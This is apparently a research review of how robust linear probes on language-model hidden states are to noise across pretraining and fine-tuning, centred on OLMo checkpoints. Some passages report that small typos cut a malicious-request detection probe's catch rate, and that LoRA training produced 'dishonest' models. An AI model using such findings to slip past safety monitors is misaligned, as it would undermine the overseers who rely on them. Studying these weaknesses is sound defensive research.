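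A dominant entry inflates the RMS. If the hidden states average to zero and a probe does not use the largest entry, leaving that entry out of the RMS would raise the normalised σ* by 56% in Qwen, 21% in Llama and less than 1% in OLMo-3. The OLMo-3 figure is mildly reassuring for the results on OLMo-2 1B, a model from the same family, but Reblitz-Richardson does not give the largest entry's share for that model.

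Covariance-matched noise has a worse problem in such models, because almost all of it lies along the dominant direction. Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions to match each model's covariance, and in Qwen many of them were almost parallel. The 95th percentile of the cosine similarity between pairs, which is 1 for parallel vectors, was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3. The result of a noise test in Qwen would therefore depend mainly on how much weight the probe gives the dominant direction.

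The usual remedy is to standardise the entries before fitting the probe. This equalises the entries' variances but leaves their correlations, so it is weaker than whitening. It also removes real differences in variance along with the unwanted ones. An alternative is to remove every entry that holds more than 5% of the variance. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's tests, which measured how much of a model's refusal direction lay within a set of moral directions, the two remedies led to opposite conclusions. When this happens, Reblitz-Richardson advises changing the prompt format or the token position rather than trusting either result.

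The token position matters because dominant entries affect some tokens more than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the large entry affected the tokens of the user's request but not the control token just before the model's answer, where the PR was about 10. Massive activations, the extreme values behind many dominant entries, are usually concentrated at one token, often the first. Averaging over a sentence can therefore include one token's extreme value in the sentence vector, while a probe on the last token may avoid it.

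No fixed list of entries to exclude exists, either. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and no entry was among the three largest in more than one run. In one run, the leading entries grew from almost the same size as the rest to about 17 times as large by the end of training. RMS normalisation corrects for changes in overall size between checkpoints, but not for changes in shape like this one.

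### Rounding errors as a yardstick

A σ* of 15 is easier to judge when compared with disturbances that occur in practice. Rounding error is one of the smallest. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results. The order can depend on the batch size, the number of texts the model processes at once.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how much changing the batch size moves the hidden state at the last prompt token in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the median change was 0.5% to 1.3% of the hidden state's length, depending on the model. In float16, which stores three more binary digits of precision, the change was about one eighth as large. In 32-bit precision, it was zero or close to it.

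Across all the changes of batch size and precision that Khatri compared, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications of prompts flipped. For batch-size changes in bfloat16 alone, the figure was 0.143%, or about one in 700. The same changes altered the model's choice of next token more often, in 2.1% of cases, because the vocabulary is huge and the top two candidates are often nearly tied.

A shift of 1% of the hidden state's length corresponds to a normalised σ of about 0.01. That is a tenth of the lowest level on the published noise grid and 1,500 times smaller than a σ* of 15. A drop in σ* from 15 to 10 therefore makes no practical difference to whether a probe still works after a change of batch size.

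Rounding noise isn't isotropic, though. Khatri found that it was largest in roughly the same directions in which the hidden states varied most, with a rank correlation of 0.88, so covariance-matched noise imitates it better than isotropic noise does. The participation ratio (PR) ranged from 1.0 to 183 across these models and depths, so the two kinds of noise can differ greatly.

Rounding can have a larger effect once the model starts generating text. With a batch-size change in bfloat16, the generated text had diverged by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Almost all changes in a probe's classification at that token came from differences in the text. Across all comparisons, the classification changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged and in only 0.15% of cases where it hadn't.

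### Typos as a yardstick

A typo moves the hidden state much further. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced single letters with characters from neighbouring keys in prompts for three models. At the altered token, the hidden state kept its length but rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average. A vector of length R that rotates by an angle θ moves a distance of 2R·sin(θ/2), so these rotations moved the hidden state by 73% to 94% of its length.

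The effect faded to less than 15% of its original strength within about the next ten tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, a typo ten tokens before the end of a message rotated the hidden state at the end by only 4.7 degrees. Replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated it by 26.4 degrees, not far below the 34.6 degrees between two unrelated prompts.

David and colleagues then tested a linear probe that flags malicious requests from the hidden state at the end of the user's message. They added about three small typing errors to each message, several of them near the end. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, the share of malicious messages that the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Small shifts in score matter a great deal at such a strict false-alarm rate. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

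A more flexible classifier reading the same token did no better and lost 12.5 points. Averaging the last 16 tokens reduced the loss to 0.87 points, because most of those tokens were barely affected. Averaging was less useful when David and colleagues put a typo in every second word. The 16-token average then lost 4.5 points, the single-token probe lost 6.9, and a probe that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8.

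### Length and direction

Typos change the direction of a hidden state but not its length, so it matters whether the direction or the length holds the information. Klubička and Kelleher tested this in 2022 with two kinds of noise. In one condition they replaced a sentence vector's entries while keeping its length, and in the other they gave each vector a random length while keeping its direction. They retrained the probe 50 times for each condition and compared the average scores.

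In BERT, an older language model, the direction of a sentence's vector held nearly all the information about whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. A probe for detecting the swap scored 0.938 on the original vectors and 0.937 on vectors with random lengths, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.556 on vectors with random entries and the original lengths, and 0.497 when both were random, so length alone carried a little information. Sentences with swapped words tended to have shorter vectors, which Klubička and Kelleher suggest may reflect how BERT handles words that don't fit their context.

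For measuring critical noise, dividing all of a layer's hidden states at a given checkpoint by one RMS value is better than scaling each sentence's vector to length 1. The single RMS value preserves differences in vector length between sentences, which the probe may be using, while scaling each vector to length 1 removes them.

It also helps explain how typos can hurt a probe that far larger random noise would barely affect. In the imaginary layer above, a shift of 80% of the hidden state's length is 36 units long, and the typical margin is 4.2. Isotropic noise of that length would move a sentence about 0.8 units towards or away from the boundary and flip almost no predictions. But a shift of the same length with a cosine of 0.12 to **w** would reach the boundary. That is about five times the typical cosine of a random direction, 0.02. Edits to the text can easily be aligned that well, since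 activations along the probe's direction vary with the text.

Isotropic noise cannot reveal this kind of weakness at any level, because it has no preferred direction. To find it, a researcher can make realistic edits to the test sentences that leave the labels correct, record the new hidden states, and measure how far each edit moves the hidden state along **w** as a fraction of the sentence's margin. An edit that moves the hidden state towards the boundary by more than that margin flips the probe's predicted label, however high the layer's σ* is.

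## Fragility over the course of pretraining

The main evidence on how critical noise changes during pretraining comes from Reblitz-Richardson's study of 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, up to step 36,000. Critical noise kept falling long after accuracy had levelled off when measured in raw units, but not when measured relative to the size of the activations. The fall in raw units had seemed to show that the noise test detects changes that accuracy misses.

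### The moral-word probe

Accuracy, averaged over the 16 layers, rose from 0.59 at step 0 to 0.73 at step 1,000 and 0.94 at step 4,000, then stayed near 0.95. The table gives the revised paper's averages for the start and end of this plateau.

| Average over 16 layers | Step 4,000 | Step 36,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.94 | 0.95 | almost none |
| Raw σ* | 18.3 | 4.7 | −74% |
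| RMS-normalised σ* | 13.8 | 15.0 | +9% |

Relative to the size of the activations, the probe withstood about as much noise at step 36,000 as at step 4,000. The encoding looks about four times more fragile at the end than at the start in the raw values, but these don't account for the activations shrinking over the same period.

The 9% rise is too small to count as a change in the other direction, because a single layer moving up one grid level could produce all of it. In a 16-layer model, moving one layer from 10 to the next level, 30, raises the average by 1.25. If thirteen layers are at 10 and three are at 30, for example, that move raises the average from 13.75 to 15.0.

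For the same reason, the flat normalised average is only weak evidence that nothing changed. A layer's critical noise could double without crossing a noise level on the grid, and changes as small as those in the margins of Wilam's code model would probably not show up. Averaging over layers can also hide gains in some layers that offset losses in others.

Repeating the measurement also changes the result. In the first version of the paper, the raw average at step 36,000 was 6.12, on a grid of noise levels that stopped at 10. The revised average is 4.7, even though extending the grid to 100 could only have raised it. The difference probably comes from the retrained probes, whose random starting weights had no fixed seed, and from the change to ten draws of noise per level. The same causes could explain any change of one or two units between neighbouring checkpoints.

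The 36,000 steps are also only the early part of OLMo-2 1B's pretraining. The first version of the paper describes critical noise as moving for "the entire remaining 90% of training", but that 90% refers to the sampled steps. The study did not measure critical noise between step 36,000 and the final model, so it can't show whether robustness changes later.

### The compositional probe

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the measurement with the compositional pairs, such as lying to protect a brother or to humiliate him. Here too the raw critical noise fell. Because the first run used a single random split of the data, Reblitz-Richardson added three more and fixed a rule in advance for deciding whether the decline was real. It had two conditions:

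- the average critical noise over the four seeds had to drop by at least 1.0 between steps 7,000 and 30,000;
- the standard deviation between seeds had to be smaller than that drop at both steps.

The average fell from 4.65 to 2.46. This drop of 2.19 is more than twice the larger of the two standard deviations (0.84).

The first version of the paper offered two explanations. The model's grasp of moral context may have become more brittle as training continued on text that did little to reinforce it, or the probe, with only 77% accuracy, may have had limited headroom. Reblitz-Richardson proposed to decide between them by repeating the experiment on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

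Neither explanation was needed. In the revised paper's normalised measurement, the compositional value doesn't fall at all but rises from 4.1 to 5.9.

The replication could not have exposed this because all four runs read their hidden states from the same checkpoints. Each new seed changed only which pairs went into the test set, the probe's starting weights and the random noise. In every run, the activations were smaller at step 30,000 than at step 7,000, so every run showed the same decline. Smaller activations can produce this decline even if the model still encodes the property in the same way.

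The small spread between seeds showed that the raw decline was reproducible, but the rule did not test whether the decline reflected the encoding or the scale of the activations. Training a second copy of OLMo-2 1B from scratch might not have helped, since the same training recipe would probably have shrunk its activations too. Dividing the stored hidden states by their RMS and retraining the probes took less compute and was more informative.

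Other results for this probe fit the normalised figures better than the raw ones. From about step 9,000 onwards, the probe's accuracy on held-out constructions stayed level, as did its lead over word counts, at 20 to 22 percentage points. The layer where the property was easiest to read settled between layers 8 and 10. This stability would be a little surprising if the encoding had really become half as robust.

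The revised figures rule out the reported decline, but the normalised rise from 4.1 to 5.9 doesn't establish that robustness grew. A single layer moving from grid level 3 to 10 adds 0.44 to the average, so about four layers making that move would account for the rise. The probe's accuracy also increased, from 0.71 at step 5,000 to 0.77 at step 36,000. By the margin formula, that gain alone would raise the critical noise by about a third if all sentences lie equally far from the boundary.

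### How the claim changed

The first version of the paper, from June 2026, presented a depth gradient as one of its main findings. Late layers appeared to stay robust throughout training while early layers became steadily more brittle. The table shows its evidence, which used the old grid and raw units.

| Step | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
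| 10,000 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| 15,000 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 36,000 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

The late layers look constant because 10 was the highest noise level tested. When the grid was extended, their raw critical noise also fell over training. The cap also made the gradient between early and late layers appear to widen steadily, which the raw data did not support even before any correction for scale. In the table, the ratio of late-layer to early-layer critical noise grows from 1.4 at step 10,000 to 5.6 at step 36,000. In the revised raw figures, it shrinks from 14.7 to 7.1 over the same period.

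Rescaling then removed most of what was left, as described above. The early layers were never brittle relative to their own activations. A raw critical noise of 1.8 in layers with an RMS of about 0.13 is noise roughly 14 times as large as the activations, close to the normalised average for the whole model. (The paper gives that RMS without a training step, so this is only a rough check.)

The first version's limitations section already warned that differences between layers and checkpoints might partly reflect activation scale. It said that a test using RMS-normalised noise could undercut the depth gradient, but had not yet been run. It defended raw units because each measurement used one layer at one checkpoint, where the scale is fixed. However, the main findings compared measurements across layers and checkpoints.

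The revised version reports the test, withdraws the claim that the moral-word encoding becomes more fragile after accuracy levels off, and attributes most of the depth gradient to scale. But its abstract still states that margin and redundancy "keep evolving long after accuracy plateaus". The normalised averages for the moral-word probe don't show this, and critical noise can't measure redundancy separately from the margin.

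According to Reblitz-Richardson's September 2026 note on calibrating interpretability methods, the error went unnoticed through many reviews in the working sessions that produced the result. A "fresh-context" audit, which started without the history of those sessions, found it after publication. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges using Anthropic's Claude extensively for the experimental scripts and the drafting, so "fresh context" probably means a new session with an AI model.

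Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that this proves little, and writes that the programme's written calibration rules might not have caught the error in advance. The note also covers only errors that someone caught, so it doesn't show how many remain. A simpler lesson may be that when authors have already named a threat to their main finding, they should run the control for it, particularly if it needs no new data.

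The note can't be used as a record of what the first version claimed. It reverses which layers the paper had called fragile, and it lists the raw decline from 18.3 to 4.7 as a first-version result. The first version's grid stopped at 10, so an average of 18.3 was impossible, and the published decline was from 10.0 to 6.12. The note also quotes the old values for one checkpoint, 10.0 for late layers and 1.8 for early ones, which contradict its description of the late layers as more fragile.

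### OLMo-3 7B

Reblitz-Richardson also applied the moral-word probe to OLMo-3 7B, a larger model with 32 layers, and measured accuracy at 20 checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,413,814. By the middle of training, accuracy was close to 100% in many layers. Reblitz-Richardson measured critical noise at only five of these checkpoints, in raw units and on the grid that stops at 10.

| Step | Average raw σ* |
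|---|---|
| 0 | 2.68 |
| 353,000 | 5.14 |
| 705,000 to 1,413,814 (three checkpoints) | about 5.3 |

This only partly reproduces the pattern in the smaller model, although the first version of the paper describes it as a reproduction. The late layers again had the highest values, about 10.0, compared with 6.2 for the middle layers and 2.0 for the early ones. But the average did not decline after accuracy levelled off, and that decline was the more important claim about OLMo-2 1B.

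The five values provide little information about training. The first measurement after step 0 is at step 353,000, so they miss the period when the property became decodable and the period just after. A probe on an untrained model is often too inaccurate for its critical noise to be meaningful, which makes the rise from 2.68 hard to interpret. In the late layers, critical noise is at or near the maximum of the grid, so any further increase would not be detectable.

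The flat stretch at the end is also ambiguous without the activation sizes. A constant raw value would mean that the encoding became more robust relative to the size of the activations if they shrank after step 353,000, and less robust if they grew.

The first version also reported that the most robust layer moved deeper during training, but the layer numbers were 1, 15, 16, 10 and 10, so it moved back towards the input in the second half of training. When several layers share the maximum value, choosing one as the "most robust" is arbitrary. The compositional probe had not been run on this model.

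### Properties that are harder to read

To look for changes after a probe reaches its ceiling, a researcher can add noise or choose a property that is harder to decode, so that accuracy still has room to rise. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) took the second approach with a probe for the truth of statements, trained on up to a million labels. On OLMo-3 7B, the probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and to 0.105 at the end of the second. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.072 in the released base model. Much of this improvement came long after the moral-word probe had levelled off on OLMo-2 1B.

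Similar evidence comes from OLMo-2 1B itself. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether a probe could read which items a prompt had linked together. The probe's accuracy tended to rise over 14 checkpoints, with a rank correlation of 0.85 with training step, and ended at 2.3 times chance. The trend also appeared in the 13-billion-parameter model but not in the 7-billion one, which had only six checkpoints. The public release doesn't include the code that generated the OLMo probes, so other researchers can't easily check these results.

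These studies show that hidden states keep changing in ways that matter for some properties, but not that the encoding of moral words changed.

The model's abilities can also improve much more than its probe scores. In *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026), the share of knowledge questions that an OLMo model answered correctly rose from 28% to 59% between its earliest and latest checkpoints, but the score of linear probes rose only from about 0.81 to 0.84. Probes that could learn curved boundaries got slightly worse over the same period. The choice of probe can therefore determine whether a representation seems to improve or decline.

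### The shape of the hidden states

Other researchers have measured the hidden states as a whole, without choosing a property to probe. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. They used a measure called RankMe, which estimates how many directions the hidden states make use of:

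RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal component. Two directions with equal variance give a RankMe of 2, and two with variances of 3 and 1 give about 1.75. RankMe is similar to the participation ratio, which is 1.6 in the second case.

RankMe depends only on each singular value's share of the total, so multiplying every hidden state by the same number leaves it unchanged. The shrinking activation scale that made the raw noise test misleading therefore can't affect it.

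Li and colleagues found three phases in pretraining. While the learning rate was still rising at the start of training, the hidden states collapsed onto a few directions. They then spread out, and RankMe grew by a factor of two to three. After that, the variance became concentrated in fewer directions again. The training loss fell almost steadily through all three phases. The phases appeared in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and also in the intermediate layers. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and contraction later in training.

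During the expansion phase, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. In the Pythia models, accuracy on trivia questions rose mostly during the later contraction phase, when that match had stopped improving.

To explain the pattern, Li and colleagues trained a very simple linear model. It went through the same phases only if some classes were more common than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Removing either condition eliminated the final contraction. Language models meet both conditions, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. In the simple model, the common classes separated first, and the rare ones separated later and had to share directions already in use, which concentrated the variance. Li and colleagues describe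 their findings on real models as mainly correlational, though.

This is good evidence that hidden states change shape during pretraining, but only indirect evidence about any single property. In OLMo-2 1B, deleting the ten directions with the most variance barely lowered accuracy on a set of science questions, from 0.953 to 0.943, while keeping only those ten lowered it to 0.199. The directions with the most variance can therefore be nearly irrelevant to a task, and RankMe could change a great deal without affecting the directions a moral probe uses.

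It also complicates the corrected noise test. RMS normalisation doesn't correct for shape, so even the normalised values at steps 4,000 and 36,000 are not perfectly comparable.

### Information about the labels

In an earlier study of pretraining, Qian and colleagues found that the accuracy of their probes for truthfulness, toxicity and privacy levelled off early. They also estimated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For each layer, they estimated the mutual information between the hidden states and the input, represented by the first layer's activations, and between the hidden states and the label.

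Information about the input and information about the label both rose at first. Then, for most of pretraining, information about the input fell while information about the label kept rising. Qian and colleagues call these phases fitting and compression, after a pattern that other researchers had reported in smaller networks. If the label information really kept rising while accuracy only fluctuated, the hidden states were still becoming better organised around these properties.

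The result is weak evidence until it has been checked for the effect of activation scale. Mutual information is very hard to compute for vectors with thousands of entries, so Qian and colleagues used a substitute called HSIC, which measures whether examples with similar hidden states also have similar labels. Whether two hidden states count as similar depends on a distance setting. If that setting stays fixed while the activations grow or shrink, HSIC can change even if the arrangement of the examples does not. The rise in HSIC may be genuine, but it could also be an artefact of scale, as in the raw noise test.

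### Directions that keep turning

The direction that separates two classes can also change while a newly trained probe's accuracy stays the same. This happens with harmful requests in OLMo-3 7B. Subtracting the average layer 15 hidden state of harmless prompts from that of harmful prompts gives a direction for each of 39 checkpoints. Checkpoints closer together in training have more similar directions. The similarity falls gradually within a phase of training and more steeply between phases.

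These difference vectors change length mainly in early pretraining, and after that they mostly rotate. The directions for seven kinds of harm, including violence, privacy violations and financial crime, rotate almost together, and the average for harmless prompts shifts at the same times. This suggests that the whole space of hidden states is reorganising, not just the representation of harm. A pure rotation of the space would not affect the critical noise of newly trained probes.

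Independent evidence from the same checkpoints shows that activations shrink. The class averages grow in size at the start of training, then shrink for a long time before they stabilise. The spread within each class also falls by several orders of magnitude. This makes the flat average critical noise of OLMo-3 7B even harder to interpret, because it is the model with only raw values.

Accuracy is of little use for comparing checkpoints on these prompts, because the directions already separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly near step 0. They can do so because the two sets use different words. Rewording the test prompts to avoid the vocabulary of the training prompts lowers the AUROC at early checkpoints from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm. The AUROC then varies much more over training, so the high early scores were partly due to the wording of the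 original test prompts.

### Disturbances scaled to the model

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-3 32B a list of nine short sentences and added a vector to the hidden states of one of them. They avoided the problem of raw units by setting the vector's length relative to that of a typical hidden state at that layer of the same checkpoint. In the main experiment, it was four times as long. A linear probe on the last token and the model itself then separately had to identify the altered sentence.

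| Stage of pretraining | Probe accuracy | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even before the language model was trained, the probe scored 37.2%, well above the 11.1% expected from guessing and the 11.3% scored by a probe trained on shuffled labels. A network with random weights therefore already carries some trace of the disturbance from one token to another.

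The size of the gap depends on the set-up. When Rubin and colleagues altered the hidden states at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy was only 37.7%. They chose the main setting after looking at many others, partly because the released model did best with it. They caution that a disturbance of the same relative size may not disrupt every checkpoint equally, so scaling it by activation size makes comparisons fairer but not exact.

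Even so, the main result clearly shows the model changing after a probe has reached its ceiling. The probe gained less than one percentage point while the model went from guessing to answering nine in ten questions correctly.

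## Fragility after fine-tuning

The most favourable result for critical noise comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of texts. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of one OLMo-2 1B checkpoint on three kinds of text, and the copies differed in critical noise but hardly at all in probe accuracy. After the decline during pretraining turned out to be an effect of scale, the revised paper presented this experiment as the clean demonstration that the noise test detects something accuracy misses.

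The experiment used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's original weight matrices and, for some of them, trains two much thinner matrices whose product is added to the original. The experiment set the rank to 16, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix instead of about 4.2 million.

### Stories, statements and Darwin

All three copies started from the checkpoint at step 1,000, when the moral-word probe was still improving quickly. One copy trained on moral stories by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen. Another trained on moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", which a script generated from templates. The third trained on Darwin's prose, as a control without moral content. Each copy trained for 1,000 steps with the same LoRA settings, and Reblitz-Richardson then fitted new moral-word probes to it.

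| | Before tuning | Stories | Statements | Darwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of corpus (tokens) | – | 247,000 | 500,000 | 420,000 |
| Training loss, start to end | – | 4.3 to 4.0 | 5.5 to 1.0 | 5.0 to 4.4 |
| Accuracy at the best layer | about 0.80 | 0.740 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Average σ*, grid up to 10 | 7.81 | 7.38 | 5.63 | 6.94 |
| Fragile layers, out of 16 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 7 |

The last row completely determines the averages, so they are coarser measurements than they look. If every fragile layer has a σ* of 3 and every other layer has 10, then ten fragile layers give an average of (10 × 3 + 6 × 10)/16 = 5.625. Six and seven fragile layers give 7.375 and 6.9375. These match the published averages to two decimals. The same arithmetic gives five fragile layers for the checkpoint before tuning, whose average comes from the first version's pretraining results.

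On the grid, noise of strength 3 pushed accuracy below 60% in ten layers of the statement model and in six or seven layers of the others. The gap of 1.75 between the story and statement models amounts to four layers, any of which could have changed category because its accuracy fell from 61% to 59%.

### The reanalysis

For the revised paper, Reblitz-Richardson re-ran the experiment and calculated σ* directly from the margins, without a grid. The statement model's activations were about 10% smaller than the other models', so the analysis also includes a version with matched scales.

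| Average σ* from the margins | Statements | Other two models |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 2.90 | 4.11 and 4.63 |
| Matched scale | 1.37 | 1.75 and 1.87 |

In original units, the statement model's critical noise is 29% to 37% lower than that of the other two. With matched scales, it is 22% to 27% lower. The difference in scale therefore explains roughly a third of the gap.

For the story model minus the statement model, the scale-matched difference is 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91. The interval excludes zero, but only just, and it is compatible with anything from a negligible difference to a very large one. (Subtracting the averages in the table gives 0.38 or 0.50, so the 0.44 must come from a slightly different calculation, perhaps an average over bootstrap samples.)

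An earlier attempt to correct for scale used the coarse grid and made the statement model look the most robust. This was the false reversal mentioned earlier, which occurs because dividing the same grid value by activation size makes the model with smaller activations look more robust.

Reblitz-Richardson blames censoring, the cap at the highest noise level. Rounding up was probably more common here and has the same effect, since exact values of 4 and 7 both become 10 on the grid. If the ten layers of the story model with a σ* of 10 had all tolerated more noise than that, the model's average would exceed 6.25, but the exact averages are all below 5. A 10% difference in scale also can't reverse the order of the published grid averages on its own, because they differ by 19% to 24%. The re-run's layers may have rounded to different grid values, or layers with small activations may have dominated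 the average after the division.

The revised paper is inconsistent on these points. Its section on scale still describes the three models' activations as nearly identical in size and their corpora as equal in size, although one corpus is twice as large as another. Its limitations section still lists a scale-corrected repeat of the experiment as future work.

### One training run per corpus

The interval from 0.01 to 0.91 comes from a bootstrap, which recomputes a result many times on random resamples of the data. The paper does not specify what was resampled. If it was test sentences, the interval reflects how much the result depends on which sentences were in the test set. If it was layers, the method assumes that the 16 layers are independent, but they aren't, because each layer builds on the one before.

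Neither choice accounts for random variation between training runs. The reanalysis compares one model per corpus, and the paper doesn't report how much σ* varies between repeated runs. LoRA training is partly random, for example in the starting weights of the added matrices, and the experiment did not fix the random seed. Two copies trained on the same stories might differ in σ* by 0.1 or by 0.5. Without measuring that variation, we can't tell whether the 0.44 gap reflects a difference between the corpora or is ordinary for repeated runs.

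The tie in accuracy is also uncertain because the test set has only 96 sentences. Accuracies of 0.740 and 0.750 correspond to 71 and 72 correct answers. Each accuracy has a standard error of more than four percentage points, so a real difference of several points could easily have gone undetected.

The three probes tied at an accuracy that left plenty of room for a difference to show. The same kind of probe averaged about 95% a few thousand steps later in pretraining, and a classifier that only counts words reaches 86% on these pairs. A larger test set might have separated the models without any noise, so the experiment doesn't show that noise is needed.

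Accuracy in the other layers matters too, because the published accuracies are for each model's best layer, while σ* is an average over all 16. If all sentences lie equally far from the boundary, a drop in clean accuracy from 75% to 70% lowers σ* by 22%, which is as large as the smaller of the two scale-matched gaps. The toolkit's result files record clean accuracy for every layer, so anyone can check the other layers without training a new model.

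The corpora differ in repetition as well as moral content. Each training step used two sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, so 1,000 steps covered about two million tokens. That is about eight passes through the stories, five through Darwin and four through the statements. But the statements were already repetitive within a single pass. Version 0.1.0 of *DeepSteer* contains 300 moral statements, and if the script expanded that list, the model was trained on nearly 7,000 tokens of variations on each one.

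### The memorisation explanation

Reblitz-Richardson attributes the statement model's lower σ* to memorised templates. The argument has three steps:

1. The statements repeat a few patterns, such as "X is wrong", which the model can easily learn by heart.
2. Memorising them creates narrow features in many layers, and these features separate moral from neutral sentences by only a small margin.
3. Stories and scientific prose have no such patterns, so the model has to keep broader features that tolerate more noise.

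The training loss supports the first step. In nats, the statement model's loss of 1.0 means it gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, while the final loss of 4.0 on the stories corresponds to less than 2%. The statement model clearly learned to predict its corpus, though it may have learned the templates without memorising individual statements.

The second step has no direct support. The probe's test sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", don't resemble "Stealing is wrong". The explanation therefore requires that memorising one kind of sentence changes how the model represents another, and the experiment did not examine how that would happen. The paper also cites a similar pattern in pretraining, where early layers seemed to become more brittle over time, but most of that pattern disappeared after the correction for scale.

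A better test would vary repetition and moral content separately, using four corpora of equal size: repeated moral statements, repeated neutral statements such as "Copper is a metal", varied moral text and varied neutral text. If memorised templates lower σ*, both repeated corpora should lower it and varied moral text should not. If only the repeated moral statements lower it, the cause must also involve their content.

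The timing of the fall in σ* is easier to check. Reblitz-Richardson measured accuracy and σ* every 100 steps of fine-tuning. If memorisation is responsible, σ* should fall at about the same time as the training loss. A fall in σ* long before the loss dropped would count against the explanation. However, the existing measurements use the coarse grid, so they could only detect a layer's σ* falling from 10 to 3.

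### Evidence from other kinds of post-training

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant through instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers), preference training (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs). Apparently no one has published measurements of a probe's critical noise before and after any of these stages. Results from several closely related studies show what such a comparison would have to control for.

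*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tests six preference-training methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Probes were trained to tell preferred from rejected answers before and after the preference training. KTO and GRPO made the answers easier to separate, PPO and SimPO had little effect, and DPO and ORPO made them harder to separate in two of the three models. The starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the study measures the effect of additional preference training rather than the combined effect of all training after pretraining.

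Some of the loss may reflect damage to the models. ORPO reduced separability in two models, Llama and Qwen, and it also lowered their scores on a conversation benchmark, from 6.33 to 2.12 for Llama and from 7.35 to 5.41 for Qwen. DPO is more interesting because both models kept their benchmark scores.

Sinha and colleagues also report the length of each probe's weight vector. The margin is the probe's score divided by this length, so for the same scores, a longer vector means a smaller margin. After GRPO, the length reached 48 at Llama's best layer, while KTO combined the best separation with a much shorter vector. This suggests that KTO may leave wider margins, but a weight vector can also be long because training ran for longer or because the activations are small. Checking this would require the scores as well.

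Disagreement among annotators limits how accurate a probe trained on preference labels can be. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), probes on pretrained and preference-trained models reached 75% to 80% accuracy on one dataset but only about 58% to 62% on another, where human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. Many of a probe's apparent errors on such data are really disputed labels, and each one lowers the average margin. Many layers would also be below a 60% accuracy threshold before any noise is added, which leaves σ* undefined for them.

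Post-training can also make a property harder to read with a new probe. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), toxicity probes retrained after DPO guided by a text classifier had an AUROC of 0.770, while probes trained before DPO and not used in it scored 0.866. Drift can't explain the new probes' low score, because it would have hurt the old probes more. When DPO was guided by the scores of ten probes instead, retrained probes reached 0.992. Two models with the same training method can therefore have very different clean accuracy, and a comparison of their σ* would have to account for that.

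*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) is the closest study in method. Zolfaghari used LoRA to train "honest" and "dishonest" versions of five models on correct and incorrect answers, then added Gaussian noise to their activations. Late layers tolerated the most noise, as in the uncorrected OLMo results, which also used noise in raw units. Without noise, AUROC was 0.72 to 0.84 in the original models and nearly 1.00 after tuning. Zolfaghari didn't test the original models with noise, so the study can't show whether tuning changed their tolerance of it.

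Part of that rise in AUROC may be unrelated to honesty. As a control, Zolfaghari trained two more copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe distinguished their activations with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Any two LoRA runs seem to leave recognisable traces in the activations. A probe trained on hidden states from two differently tuned models can therefore succeed by identifying the model, so each model needs a separate probe trained only on its own hidden states.

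Scale causes a similar problem in a model's answers. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measured the margin by which models prefer a true answer to a false one, and how far pressure from a user shifts it. Instruction tuning greatly increased the margin in favor of the truth, but when each shift was expressed relative to the model's own spread of margins, tuned models were not detectably more resistant to pressure. Although the paper measured this margin in outputs rather than hidden states, the result shows why a larger margin after tuning needs to be corrected for scale before it is treated as evidence of greater resistance.

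### How to compare post-training stages

A sound comparison uses one pretrained model and a copy saved after each later training stage. Every model should receive the same tokens. Assistant models usually receive requests in special formatting, but adding it only for the tuned copies would change their hidden states for reasons unrelated to training. If results on formatted text matter, every model should receive the text both with and without the formatting.

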